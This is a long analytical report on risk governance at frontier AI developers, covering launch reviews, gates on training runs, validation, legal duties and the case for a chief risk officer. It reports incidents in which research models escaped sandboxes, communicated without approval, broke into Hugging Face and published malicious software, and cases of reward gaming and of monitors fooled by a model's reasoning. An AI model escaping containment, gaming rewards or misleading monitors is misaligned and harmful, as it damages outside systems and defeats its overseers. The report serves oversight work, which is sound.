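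### When a change counts as a new product

The same change log shows how hard it is to decide what needs a new review. In September, OpenAI added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as an appendix to Astra's system card. A week later it added another appendix for "dots", agents that run continuously, which it described as built on existing capabilities and powered by Astra. That may be accurate, but an agent that never stops could do things that a model answering one question at a time would not, such as trying all night to get past a security barrier. An appendix is a reasonable compromise only if somebody has tested what is different about the new product, rather than assuming that Astra's results still apply.

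OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent that substantially extends what OpenAI's systems can do. It also covers significant changes to how an existing model is deployed, such as publishing its weights or adding a major feature, if earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Smaller updates need a review if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

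The last rule is partly circular, because a company has to test an update to learn that it is unexpectedly capable. In practice, the company can run cheap automated tests on every update and save the full review for those with surprising results. But it also has to choose what to compare each update with. Suppose a rise of ten percentage points on a cyber test triggers a full review, and a model's score goes from 40% to 48%, then 55%, then 63%. No single update adds ten points, but together they add 23. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full review, as Anthropic did under its 2025 policy, would trigger a review at the second update.

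New tools and wider access can raise the risk without any change to the model. If one user in a million would attempt a serious cyberattack, a trial with 10,000 people will probably include none of them, while a release to 100 million people should include about 100. A trial without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Before widening access, the company needs evidence from people who have deliberately tried to break the safeguards.

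OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers some of these changes. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Under EU rules, the company also commits to considering at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. A fixed schedule is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, although several updates and new tools can arrive within six months.

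The OCC's old test for a modified product seems to be the best starting point because it depends on the risk, whichever part of the product changed. It would cover a new tool, a larger group of users or a disabled filter, as on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Someone still has to apply the test, and although OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases, a product team may never bring it a case that the team doesn't see as ambiguous. A risk team could find more of these cases if it had a log of every change to a model's version, tools, users and safeguards, and the authority to send any entry for review.

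## Risk oversight of training runs and research

A launch review can start too late, even if it catches every change to a product, because some risks arise before release. A new model's weights exist long before its release, so a thief could copy them during training. Developers also use new models internally before release, to write code and run experiments. Even a test for dangerous abilities can do damage if the model gets out of the test environment, and in 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside companies' systems during tests.

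Some models never come up for a launch review. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was a research model the company did not intend to release. One of the three models in the first incidents Anthropic disclosed was also a research model its developer did not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

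### Research decisions a risk team could review

A second line can't review every experiment, but a few kinds of decision largely determine how much risk the research creates. In the table, "checkpoint" means a saved copy of a partly trained model.

| Decision | What could go wrong | Question for the risk team |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large run | The model learns to attack the network it trains on | Would security hold against the strongest model this run might produce? |
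| Continuing past a checkpoint | Cheating becomes more common as training goes on | How has the model's behaviour changed since the last checkpoint? |
| Changing the training method | A new reward teaches the model to hide its mistakes | Who, apart from its designers, has looked for flaws in it? |
| Giving a model internal access or autonomy | A coding agent weakens the software that monitors it | What can the model reach, and who would notice? |
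| Running a hazardous evaluation | The model attacks a real company instead of the practice target | Has anyone checked the isolation since the last change? |
| Publishing results | A paper gives attackers a working method | Do defenders gain more from it than attackers? |

### Rules on further training

OpenAI has the strictest published rule on development. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it, and extends this caution to models that the company expects to reach that level. If OpenAI's own forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company will also choose a development checkpoint itself and apply the framework to it.

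In August 2026, OpenAI made the start of its largest planned training run depend on evidence from smaller runs. It did not announce what results would be good enough or who would decide.

At Anthropic, the RSO approves "relevant" development decisions, but the policy doesn't define which decisions are relevant. Since its February 2026 rewrite, the policy has also set no fixed amount of training that would bring a run to the RSO's attention.

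Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the most permissive of the three on this point. Google may run its risk checks on various checkpoints, but it requires a full assessment of critical capabilities only before a model's first external deployment. If a model crosses one of the framework's thresholds, Google must protect the weights adequately before it accepts the risk of further development, but it can continue training without deployment safeguards such as monitoring. This version, from April, was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

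### Rules on internal use

Google's rules on internal use depend on the type of danger. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it requires deployment safeguards only when people outside the company will use the model. For models that could speed up AI research, or that are good at hiding their actions, it also requires these safeguards for "high-risk" internal deployment. In 2025, Google DeepMind described the internal requirement as covering "large-scale" deployments of models with advanced research abilities. The newer wording could cover a small but dangerous use, although Google decides which uses are high-risk.

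The distinction makes sense for weapons, since a company's own staff are less likely than the public to want them. It works less well for hacking, which can happen without a malicious user. In the Hugging Face incident, a model with strong cyber skills used a bad method to complete its task.

OpenAI's framework addresses this danger more directly. It requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model that reaches the High level in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. OpenAI reasons that such a model might get past the company's sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitoring, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also allows the company to approve continued development and internal use when the residual risk is acceptable.

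AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company but objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't specify how certain it must be that the safeguards work. The criticism is fair, and it applies at least as well to Google's "acceptable level" of risk.

Anthropic mostly reviews internal use of its models after that use has begun. If it starts using one of its riskier models internally between two Risk Reports, it must explain in the next report how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. A careless decision would then embarrass the company, but the review comes too late to prevent it.

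Anthropic also has a more ambitious plan, which it calls "eyes on everything". The company would collect logs of all critical AI-development activity in one place. It would then use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that conflicts with the constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how its models should behave. With these logs, a second-line risk team would no longer depend on researchers to report what they were doing. Anthropic links the plan to its threshold for automated research, but a risk team could use the logs well before that threshold is reached.

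For the same threshold, Anthropic recommends that all frontier developers limit the ability of even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers to bypass the rules on internal use. It does not promise to follow this recommendation regardless of what its competitors do.

The rules on publication mainly cover safety reports. Anthropic can redact details from a Risk Report if someone could use them to cause harm, and OpenAI can summarise its test results for the same reason. Research papers and incident reports can also contain such details. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic published the transcript of one of its models attacking real systems so that other researchers could study it. Such a transcript may also help attackers, and a risk team could ask who had weighed that risk against the benefit to researchers.

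### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident began in training, about two months before the break-in. In May and June, research models undergoing reinforcement learning found unapproved ways to communicate with one another and to reach the internet. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the models' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know how significant the earlier observations were. Staff repaired the affected service, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed.

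The models regained access within days. They began breaking into Hugging Face's systems around 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

A second line could most usefully have challenged the decision to resume the evaluations. The security team treated the problem as a service fault and fixed it. A risk team that had seen the May observations might have asked why the models kept looking for a way out, and whether they would look for another.

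A reviewer without hacking expertise could have found a second weakness. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 had never been solved correctly by any OpenAI model before the incident. These tasks made up 93% of those that the models discussed with one another during the incident. Some tasks may have had no solution, so a model that kept trying had good reason to look for answers elsewhere.

OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the incident, so the system might perform worse against a new kind of attack.

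OpenAI has since been writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These changes address the July failure quite directly. The company has not published the names or job titles of the people with these powers.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched old records and found its own incidents. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four cases in which models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises set up by one outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but the partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

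Axios reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left the connection open. This can easily happen when neither side is responsible for checking the environment just before a test. The incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic discovered one from January 2026 only in August, because its first search had missed some of the records.

In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, but by September it had concluded that they were both. The models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The assessment found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions or work together. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had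 been isolated as intended.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company changed. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It then asked every partner that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept a set of conditions, which it also follows internally:

- check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed
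- let the model try to break out first, under close supervision and without internet access
- confirm that the task has a solution
- state in the instructions what the model may and may not touch
- monitor the run live, and end it if the model goes outside those limits

Several of these conditions would have helped at OpenAI too. But checking that the sandbox was sealed would not have been enough there, because OpenAI had tested it and the models escaped through unknown flaws. Anthropic's conditions also work like a checklist and do not require a named person to approve a hazardous test. A risk officer could fill that role, and would be well placed to refuse when a partner had skipped a step to save time.

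Both companies had put considerable effort into monitoring the models their own staff used but had left gaps in monitoring evaluations, which they tended to think of as a safety measure rather than a source of risk.

### Validators in banks

Banks have long separated the people who build a model from the people who check it. A model here is a calculation, such as a formula that estimates how many borrowers will default. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the OCC asked banks to give the checking, called validation, to people who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. These validators examined the theory and data behind the model, monitored it in use, and compared its forecasts with what happened.

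US agencies replaced their model risk guidance in 2026, but the older text is still useful to AI developers because it explains what makes a challenge to a model effective. Validators need the right incentives, enough skill, and enough influence to get the model changed.

Suppose a bank's developers build a formula that predicts 2% of borrowers will default. Validators test it on loans the developers had not used and find that 3% defaulted. On $1 billion of loans, the difference is $10 million in extra defaults, so the bank might restrict the formula to smaller loans until the developers correct it.

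An AI developer could compare forecasts with results in the same way. If the research team predicted that a model would solve 30 of 100 hacking tasks and it solves 55, the company has probably planned its safeguards for a weaker model.

An AI model's validators have to start earlier than a bank's, because the model can do harm while it is still in training. A faulty loan formula does no harm until the bank uses it to lend money, so validating it before use is early enough.

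In April 2026, Anthropic tried something close to validation on its reinforcement learning environments, the exercises on which a model practises and earns rewards. New environments had been arriving faster than the company could check them. Anthropic stopped all changes to the environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. During this time, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

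Some human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. Under the banks' approach, only someone with no stake in getting the environment back into use could dismiss a warning.

Flawed training environments can do serious harm. To find out how much, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In tests where another model simulated the results of every action, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, none of which were real. The experiment was itself a good candidate for second-line review because it deliberately created a model with dangerous behavior.

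### A training run with gates

A company can build review into a training run by setting in advance when to pause, what to test and who decides whether to continue. Suppose a developer plans a reinforcement learning run that will take 100 days and cost $200 million, spread evenly. It saves a copy of the model every five days and pauses for two days of tests after using 25%, 50% and 75% of the planned computing power.

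| Computing power used | Test | Condition for going on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | The previous model tries to break out of the training environment | It fails | Chief executive, subject to the CRO's veto |
| 25% | 200 tasks that offer a chance to cheat | The model cheats on at most four | Head of research |
| 50% and 75% | The same, plus 100 hacking tasks | At most four cheats and 40 hacking tasks solved | Head of research, subject to the CRO's veto |
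| 100% | The same, plus 100 attempts to evade the monitors | The monitors also catch at least 95 attempts | Head of research, subject to the CRO's veto, before any internal use |

At the first stop, the model cheats on three tasks, and the run continues. At the 50% stop, it cheats on nine. The head of research wants to continue because most of the cheating consists of reading answers left in a file, and the team could train the habit away later. The CRO vetoes this because a model that has learned to look for answers in files may also look for them on other computers.

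The team tests the saved copies and finds that the cheating increased after the 40% mark, when the team added a new set of exercises. It goes back to the 40% copy, removes the faulty exercises and resumes training. The company loses ten days of training and $20 million. If it had tested the model only at the end and gone back to the same copy, it would have lost 60 days and $120 million.

The three stops take six days in total and save 50 in this case. On time alone, they are worthwhile if the chance of such a problem is above 6/50, or 12%. Also counting any harm the model might do in the meantime would make them more valuable.

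Anthropic has intervened during a training run without fixed gates. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model had begun to game its rewards, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI learned only afterwards that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face incident. A test partway through that run might have revealed the trend if it had measured those behaviours.

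In the example, a model that cheats 3% of the time would still pass the 200-task test about 28% of the time, so the company should rerun the test with more tasks when a result is close. It also needs a rule for problems that arise between gates. Anyone on duty should be able to pause the run, but only the person named for the next gate should be able to restart it.

### Delay and secrecy

Many researchers would object that reviews slow them down, and events in 2026 partly support them. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from its new security standards, and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. Even two-day delays would add up if a company imposed them on every experiment.

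Most experiments don't need an approval gate. A company could require one only above a certain amount of computing power, or when a model can run code, reach a network or work for hours without supervision. If 20 of 2,000 experiments a month met one of these conditions, the other 1,980 could go ahead as before. A company can also decide which work resumes first after a pause. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research when it moved work into its more secure environments.

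Secrecy is a harder problem, because training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets and every additional reviewer could leak them. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped sending fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, partly because the company was growing and some of the information was so sensitive. But a second line needs only a few people with full access, and Anthropic has already agreed to let METR's investigators see a wide range of records and speak to staff about confidential matters. Secrecy between teams can also cause problems. The people who handled OpenAI's outage in July lacked information that their colleagues had.

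### Research that nobody can plan in advance

Researchers often can't fully describe an experiment before they run it, because the first results determine what they try next. A bank can define a new loan before offering it, but a research team that had to define every step in advance would either stop exploring or write plans too vague to review meaningfully.

The risk team could approve limits instead of plans. A research team might be allowed to use up to a set amount of computing power for a month, with no internet access and no contact between agents, and to run any experiment within those limits. It would need a new review only to exceed them, or if the model did something unexpected, such as trying to escape its sandbox. The second condition matters because limits approved for one model may be too loose for the next. It also depends on researchers reporting odd behaviour even when doing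 so may delay their own work, which is another reason to have an independent log.

### Reviewers who rely on AI

A risk team at an AI developer can't read all the evidence itself. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Reading those 9.2 million at five minutes each would take people about 380 person-years, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

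The reviewing models can make the same mistakes as the models they review. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's policy addresses a worse case, in which AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment and may have manipulated the evidence. It recommends very high standards of proof for companies that reach that point.

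Without AI reviewers, most of the records would go unread, so the practical answer is to keep them but avoid depending on one kind of evidence. Network logs show whether a model connected to an outside computer, regardless of what the model wrote about it. A monitor that saw only the model's actions could not have been influenced by its reasoning, but it might have missed a plan the model had not yet carried out. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. People on the risk team could also read a random sample of the transcripts the AI reviewers had cleared.

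## Compliance functions and risk functions compared

A risk team that oversees training runs does some of the same work as a compliance team. Both read records, check whether staff followed a procedure, and tell senior people what they find. But a compliance team checks whether the company has met a rule, which may come from a law, a regulator or the company's own binding commitments. A risk team judges how much harm a decision could cause and whether that is acceptable, even if no rule applies.

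Compliance and risk functions have become harder to tell apart because rules in California and the EU now attach legal consequences to the risk policies that AI developers write for themselves.

### A lawful launch and a late filing

Suppose a developer's board privately decides to release a model only if its filters stop at least 99.9% of dangerous biology requests, and a new model's filters stop 99.6%. No law sets a minimum and the company has never published its own, so a compliance officer would find no rule against the launch. A risk officer would object because the filters let through four dangerous requests in every 1,000, four times as many as the board accepted.

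A month later the same company releases a frontier model that is weaker than one it already sells. The risk team sees no reason to object. California requires a developer to publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model, but the product team publishes it four days late. The compliance officer has to deal with a violation, although the delay put nobody in danger.

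The break-in at Hugging Face was a case of serious risk outside the rules. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) did not apply to it. The law's text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them involve actual harm, such as a death or an injury. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that amendments had narrowed some of the categories to require actual harm.

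A compliance team that looked only at SB 53 would therefore have had nothing to report, while a risk team would have treated the break-in as one of the most serious events of the year. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thinks the gap was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company's request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards".

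### How banks separate the two

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005) defines compliance risk as the risk that a bank will face penalties, lose a material amount of money or damage its reputation because it broke a law, a regulation or a code of conduct. An accident that involved no rule violation falls outside this definition, even if it hurt many people. An AI developer that relied only on its compliance staff would have nobody responsible for such accidents.

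The Basel Committee lets a bank put its compliance staff in the risk department or in a separate one. Either way, they must be separate from internal audit, which periodically reviews their work. In some banks, lawyers advise on what the rules mean and compliance staff monitor whether people follow them. For EU insurers, Solvency II lists compliance and risk management as separate key functions.

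A head of compliance has a weaker position than a chief risk officer (CRO). The Basel Committee expects the head of compliance to report to senior management and go directly to the board when necessary, whereas a CRO should routinely report to the board or its risk committee. If the head of compliance leaves, the bank should tell its board and supervisor why, but the board or risk committee has to approve the removal of a CRO. One possible reason is that a broken rule is easier to prove than an excessive risk. Someone who finds a missed filing can point to the rule and the date, but a CRO often has to persuade people with an estimate.

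The rules on conflicts of interest are much the same for compliance and risk functions. Compliance staff may generally receive a bonus linked to the whole bank's results, but not to those of the business they check.

If a bank has a committee for new products, compliance staff should sit on it. In an AI developer's launch review, compliance staff could check that the company had made the required filings and kept its published promises, and leave the risk team to assess the residual risk.

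### The four responsibilities in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, notes that companies may use other methods instead. It also says the European Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

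The European Commission says the Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant to only a small number of companies. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about five to 15. The chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts and describes a model arrangement for each.

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
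|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or an independent council |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the risky activities, such as the head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring | Help and check the owners, and conduct risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer or a vice president for the safety and security framework |
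| Assurance | Tell the board or an independent body whether the arrangements are adequate | The most senior internal auditor, or a suitable sub-committee |

This is the three lines model with the board above it. The first line owns the risk, the second provides support and monitoring, and the third provides assurance. The Code bars the executive in charge of support and monitoring from also being responsible for research or product development. A chief scientist who also served as risk officer, as Jared Kaplan did at Anthropic, would not fit this model, and neither would an executive who ran both research and safety, as at OpenAI since July 2026.

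The Code presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if it follows all four parts of the arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, but another division may also be acceptable if it suits the company's structure. Smaller companies can use simpler versions, such as making one director responsible for oversight.

The Code also requires a company's management bodies to check whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. That would give a risk officer grounds to complain to the directors if the research team kept all the computing power for training.

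None of the Code's examples is a compliance officer, although companies use the Code to comply with a law. The Code makes the risk judgement itself a legal matter. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), under one of the Code's measures, companies that sign it decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether they deem its systemic risks acceptable. If the developer in the earlier example had adopted its 99.9% limit as its test of acceptable risk under the Code, launching at 99.6% would have violated both its commitment under the Code and its board's decision.

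### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

California's law is similar but leaves more to the company. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity, internal use of models, and internal governance to ensure the company follows the framework. The law does not set a minimum standard for most of these topics, and it does not require a chief risk officer.

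Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), a company that fails to comply with its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case.

Suppose one developer promises in its framework that outside experts will attack its safeguards for at least 200 hours before each release, then launches a model after 150. It has broken its promise and could have to pay a penalty. A competitor that promised "appropriate testing" and stopped after 20 hours would be much harder to penalise, although its model had less testing.

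Honest mistakes can also count as violations. SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework has no exception for reasonable, good-faith mistakes, so the developer that stopped at 150 hours could be liable even if it had miscounted. The law's separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk does excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A developer must publish any material change to its framework, with its reasons, within 30 days, and must review the framework at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. A compliance team can track these deadlines regardless of who assesses the risks.

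*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's law as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while the state checks their claims. It lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state must make in carrying out the law. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so they face the same question.

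### Separate legal documents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a separate document for legal requirements and kept their older safety policies. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

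The legal document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, although OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

The half-page section on responsibility for risk management makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU Code. The directors of the Irish company oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The section does not name a risk officer or assign ownership, support and monitoring, or assurance to any executive. The public document is only a summary, so the full version for the EU authorities may be more specific.

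OpenAI's legal function works with other staff to oversee the framework's update process and determine which updates are needed to keep it adequate and state of the art. It also considers the factors behind the framework's annual assessment, including changes in the law, new model capabilities and better safeguards. Material updates go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of OpenAI Ireland for oversight.

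A lawyer can judge whether a new law requires an update, but judging whether a new model requires one takes technical knowledge. The legal team therefore depends on the safety staff to tell it what has changed.

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI models, and loss of control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and the company says it describes what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. The July 2026 version of the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and Anthropic addresses statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

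Anthropic's separation of its voluntary policy from its SB 53 framework affects what the state can enforce. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy, the Attorney General probably could not penalise it for breaking the SB 53 framework. But the ban on misleading statements might still apply if Anthropic had misdescribed how it manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI's two documents are more closely linked, because the legal one refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment governance. It is unclear whether a court would treat those details as part of the binding framework.

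Separate documents may also need different people to look after them. Anthropic did not name an equivalent of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who looks after the voluntary policy, when it announced the compliance framework.

### Chief compliance officers

OpenAI has a chief compliance officer, but its Frontier Governance Framework mentions the post only once, in a list of those who may propose updates. The others on the list are the Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The framework does not name the chief compliance officer, describe the post's duties or give it any power over launches, which OpenAI's leadership decides on after advice from the Safety Advisory Group.

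The framework commits the company to "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" to ensure that its risk management functions follow the framework. If the chief compliance officer runs these reviews, the job includes checking the people who assess the risks. Such reviews could establish that the safety team had run every required test, but not that the tests were hard enough.

The closest equivalent that Anthropic has publicly described is a compliance team, which it mentions in connection with external certifications. Such a team could also do some of the work planned for the internal teams under the White House Accord, if those teams are only meant to check controls. But a certification team or chief compliance officer would also have to assess risks to fill the EU Code's support and monitoring role.

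### Vaguer promises and displaced judgement

Legal duties could weaken risk management in two ways. Companies may write vaguer commitments because they can be penalised only for specific ones, and lawyers may take over decisions that need technical judgement.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives some support to the worry about vagueness. Each of the three sentences in its section on outside experts describes something the company "may" do, so the company could consult no outside experts and still follow the framework.

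However, safety policies were becoming less specific before SB 53 existed. In October 2024, three months before the bill was introduced, Anthropic replaced several detailed testing rules, including one to use 1% of a model's computing power to bring out its abilities, with general requirements. Anthropic said that specific methods go out of date as research advances. It gave competition as the main reason for its looser commitments in 2026. These explanations may be incomplete, but SB 53 can't have caused the 2024 changes.

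The penalty is also too small to explain much caution. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law covers. Amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million. A company's lawyers may worry more about the publicity and the cost of a court case, or about many violations at once.

Detailed commitments can be compatible with the rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the EU Code and SB 53, includes automated or other light tests each time a model's effective computing power doubles. But METR wrote the template for a hypothetical developer, so it had no reason to fear a penalty.

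The same template shows why complying with the rules does not replace judging the risk. METR warns that it does not believe the framework "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A risk officer could correctly object to such a document even if a compliance officer had correctly approved it.

The worry that lawyers will displace risk judgement is harder to test, because companies do not publish the advice behind their decisions. Legal work gets senior managers' time more easily because a filing has a deadline and a penalty for missing it, while a doubtful safety test may have neither. The interviews about bank risk committees described earlier suggested the same problem.

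Supporters of binding rules reply that companies assign people only to duties that someone can enforce. The record of voluntary promises gives them a good argument. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. The company's change log shows that it had dropped a commitment to define the tests for each higher safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic itself later argued that SB 53 prevents companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices. Under the law, a company can still drop a commitment from its framework, but it has to publish the change and defend it.

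Reporting deadlines are another reason to expect companies to assign staff to binding duties. Under the EU Code, a company has two days to report a model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. SB 53 generally allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, but 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company would struggle to meet a 24-hour deadline without someone on duty who knows whom to call.

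The legal documents also cover dangers that the voluntary ones leave out. Anthropic's compliance framework includes cyberattacks, which have no threshold of their own in its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's includes manipulation, which is not among the three areas its Preparedness Framework tracks most closely. Presumably someone at each company has to work on these subjects, but neither company has published how many people do.

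The reply seems stronger than the worry, but the staff a company hires to meet a legal duty depend on what the duty requires. SB 53 mainly requires documents, filings and adherence to the company's own framework, so a company could comply using lawyers, compliance officers and its existing safety researchers. The EU Code's model arrangement includes an executive who monitors risk and does not run research, which would require many developers to reassign responsibilities.

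A developer can also word its promises so that it gains less from being vague. It could commit either to run 200 hours of expert attacks or to publish the risk officer's reasons for accepting fewer. A launch after 150 hours would then comply with the framework if the company published those reasons. The risk officer would decide whether 150 hours was enough, and the compliance officer would check that the company had published the reasons.

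## The case for and against a bank-style chief risk officer at AI developers

Neither California's law nor the EU Code obliges an AI developer to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO), so the case for the post depends on what the officer would achieve. It has four premises:

1. The people who build and sell AI models have reasons to underrate the risks.
2. A separate officer can understand those risks well enough to challenge them.
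3. The officer's objections will change decisions.
4. The harm this prevents outweighs the cost in delay and blurred responsibility.

If all four premises are true, AI developers should appoint a CRO. But the argument is less certain than any one premise because it needs all four. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and thinks they are independent, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true.

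### Who advocates the role

The most detailed proposal comes from Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Most of them work at SaferAI, whose researchers later used the framework to score developers' safety policies. Each risk has an owner, a senior manager who decides what to do about it. The CRO advises these managers and is accountable for the risk management process, but does not make the risk decisions because doing both would create a conflict of interest. Campos and colleagues expect that without such an adviser, managers would put deadlines ahead of managing risk.

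A central risk team supports the CRO and prepares reports for management and the board. A board committee oversees management, and internal and external auditors test whether the system works. The company keeps a register that lists each risk, its owner, its level before and after safeguards, and the plan for reducing it. Unlike Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, this CRO would not approve deployments.

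Experts have supported the role since at least spring 2023, when Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked specialists about 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. Of the 38 who answered the item on CROs, 50% strongly agreed that companies should have one and 29% somewhat agreed. One person strongly disagreed. The table compares this with related items.

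| Practice | Answers | Agree | Disagree | Don't know | Mean (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of models | 51 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 1.80 |
| Board risk committee | 37 | 81% | 5% | 11% | 1.39 |
| Chief risk officer | 38 | 79% | 3% | 11% | 1.38 |
| Outside audits of governance | 37 | 86% | 3% | 5% | 1.34 |
| Internal audit team | 51 | 86% | 6% | 0% | 1.29 |

The average for all 50 practices was 1.39, so the experts supported having a CRO about as strongly as they supported the average practice. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement across the survey. The item described a CRO only as "a senior executive who is responsible for risk management", so a respondent who wanted the chief scientist to manage risk could have agreed with it. The experts also answered before the major developers had published safety frameworks.

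### Motives to underrate risk

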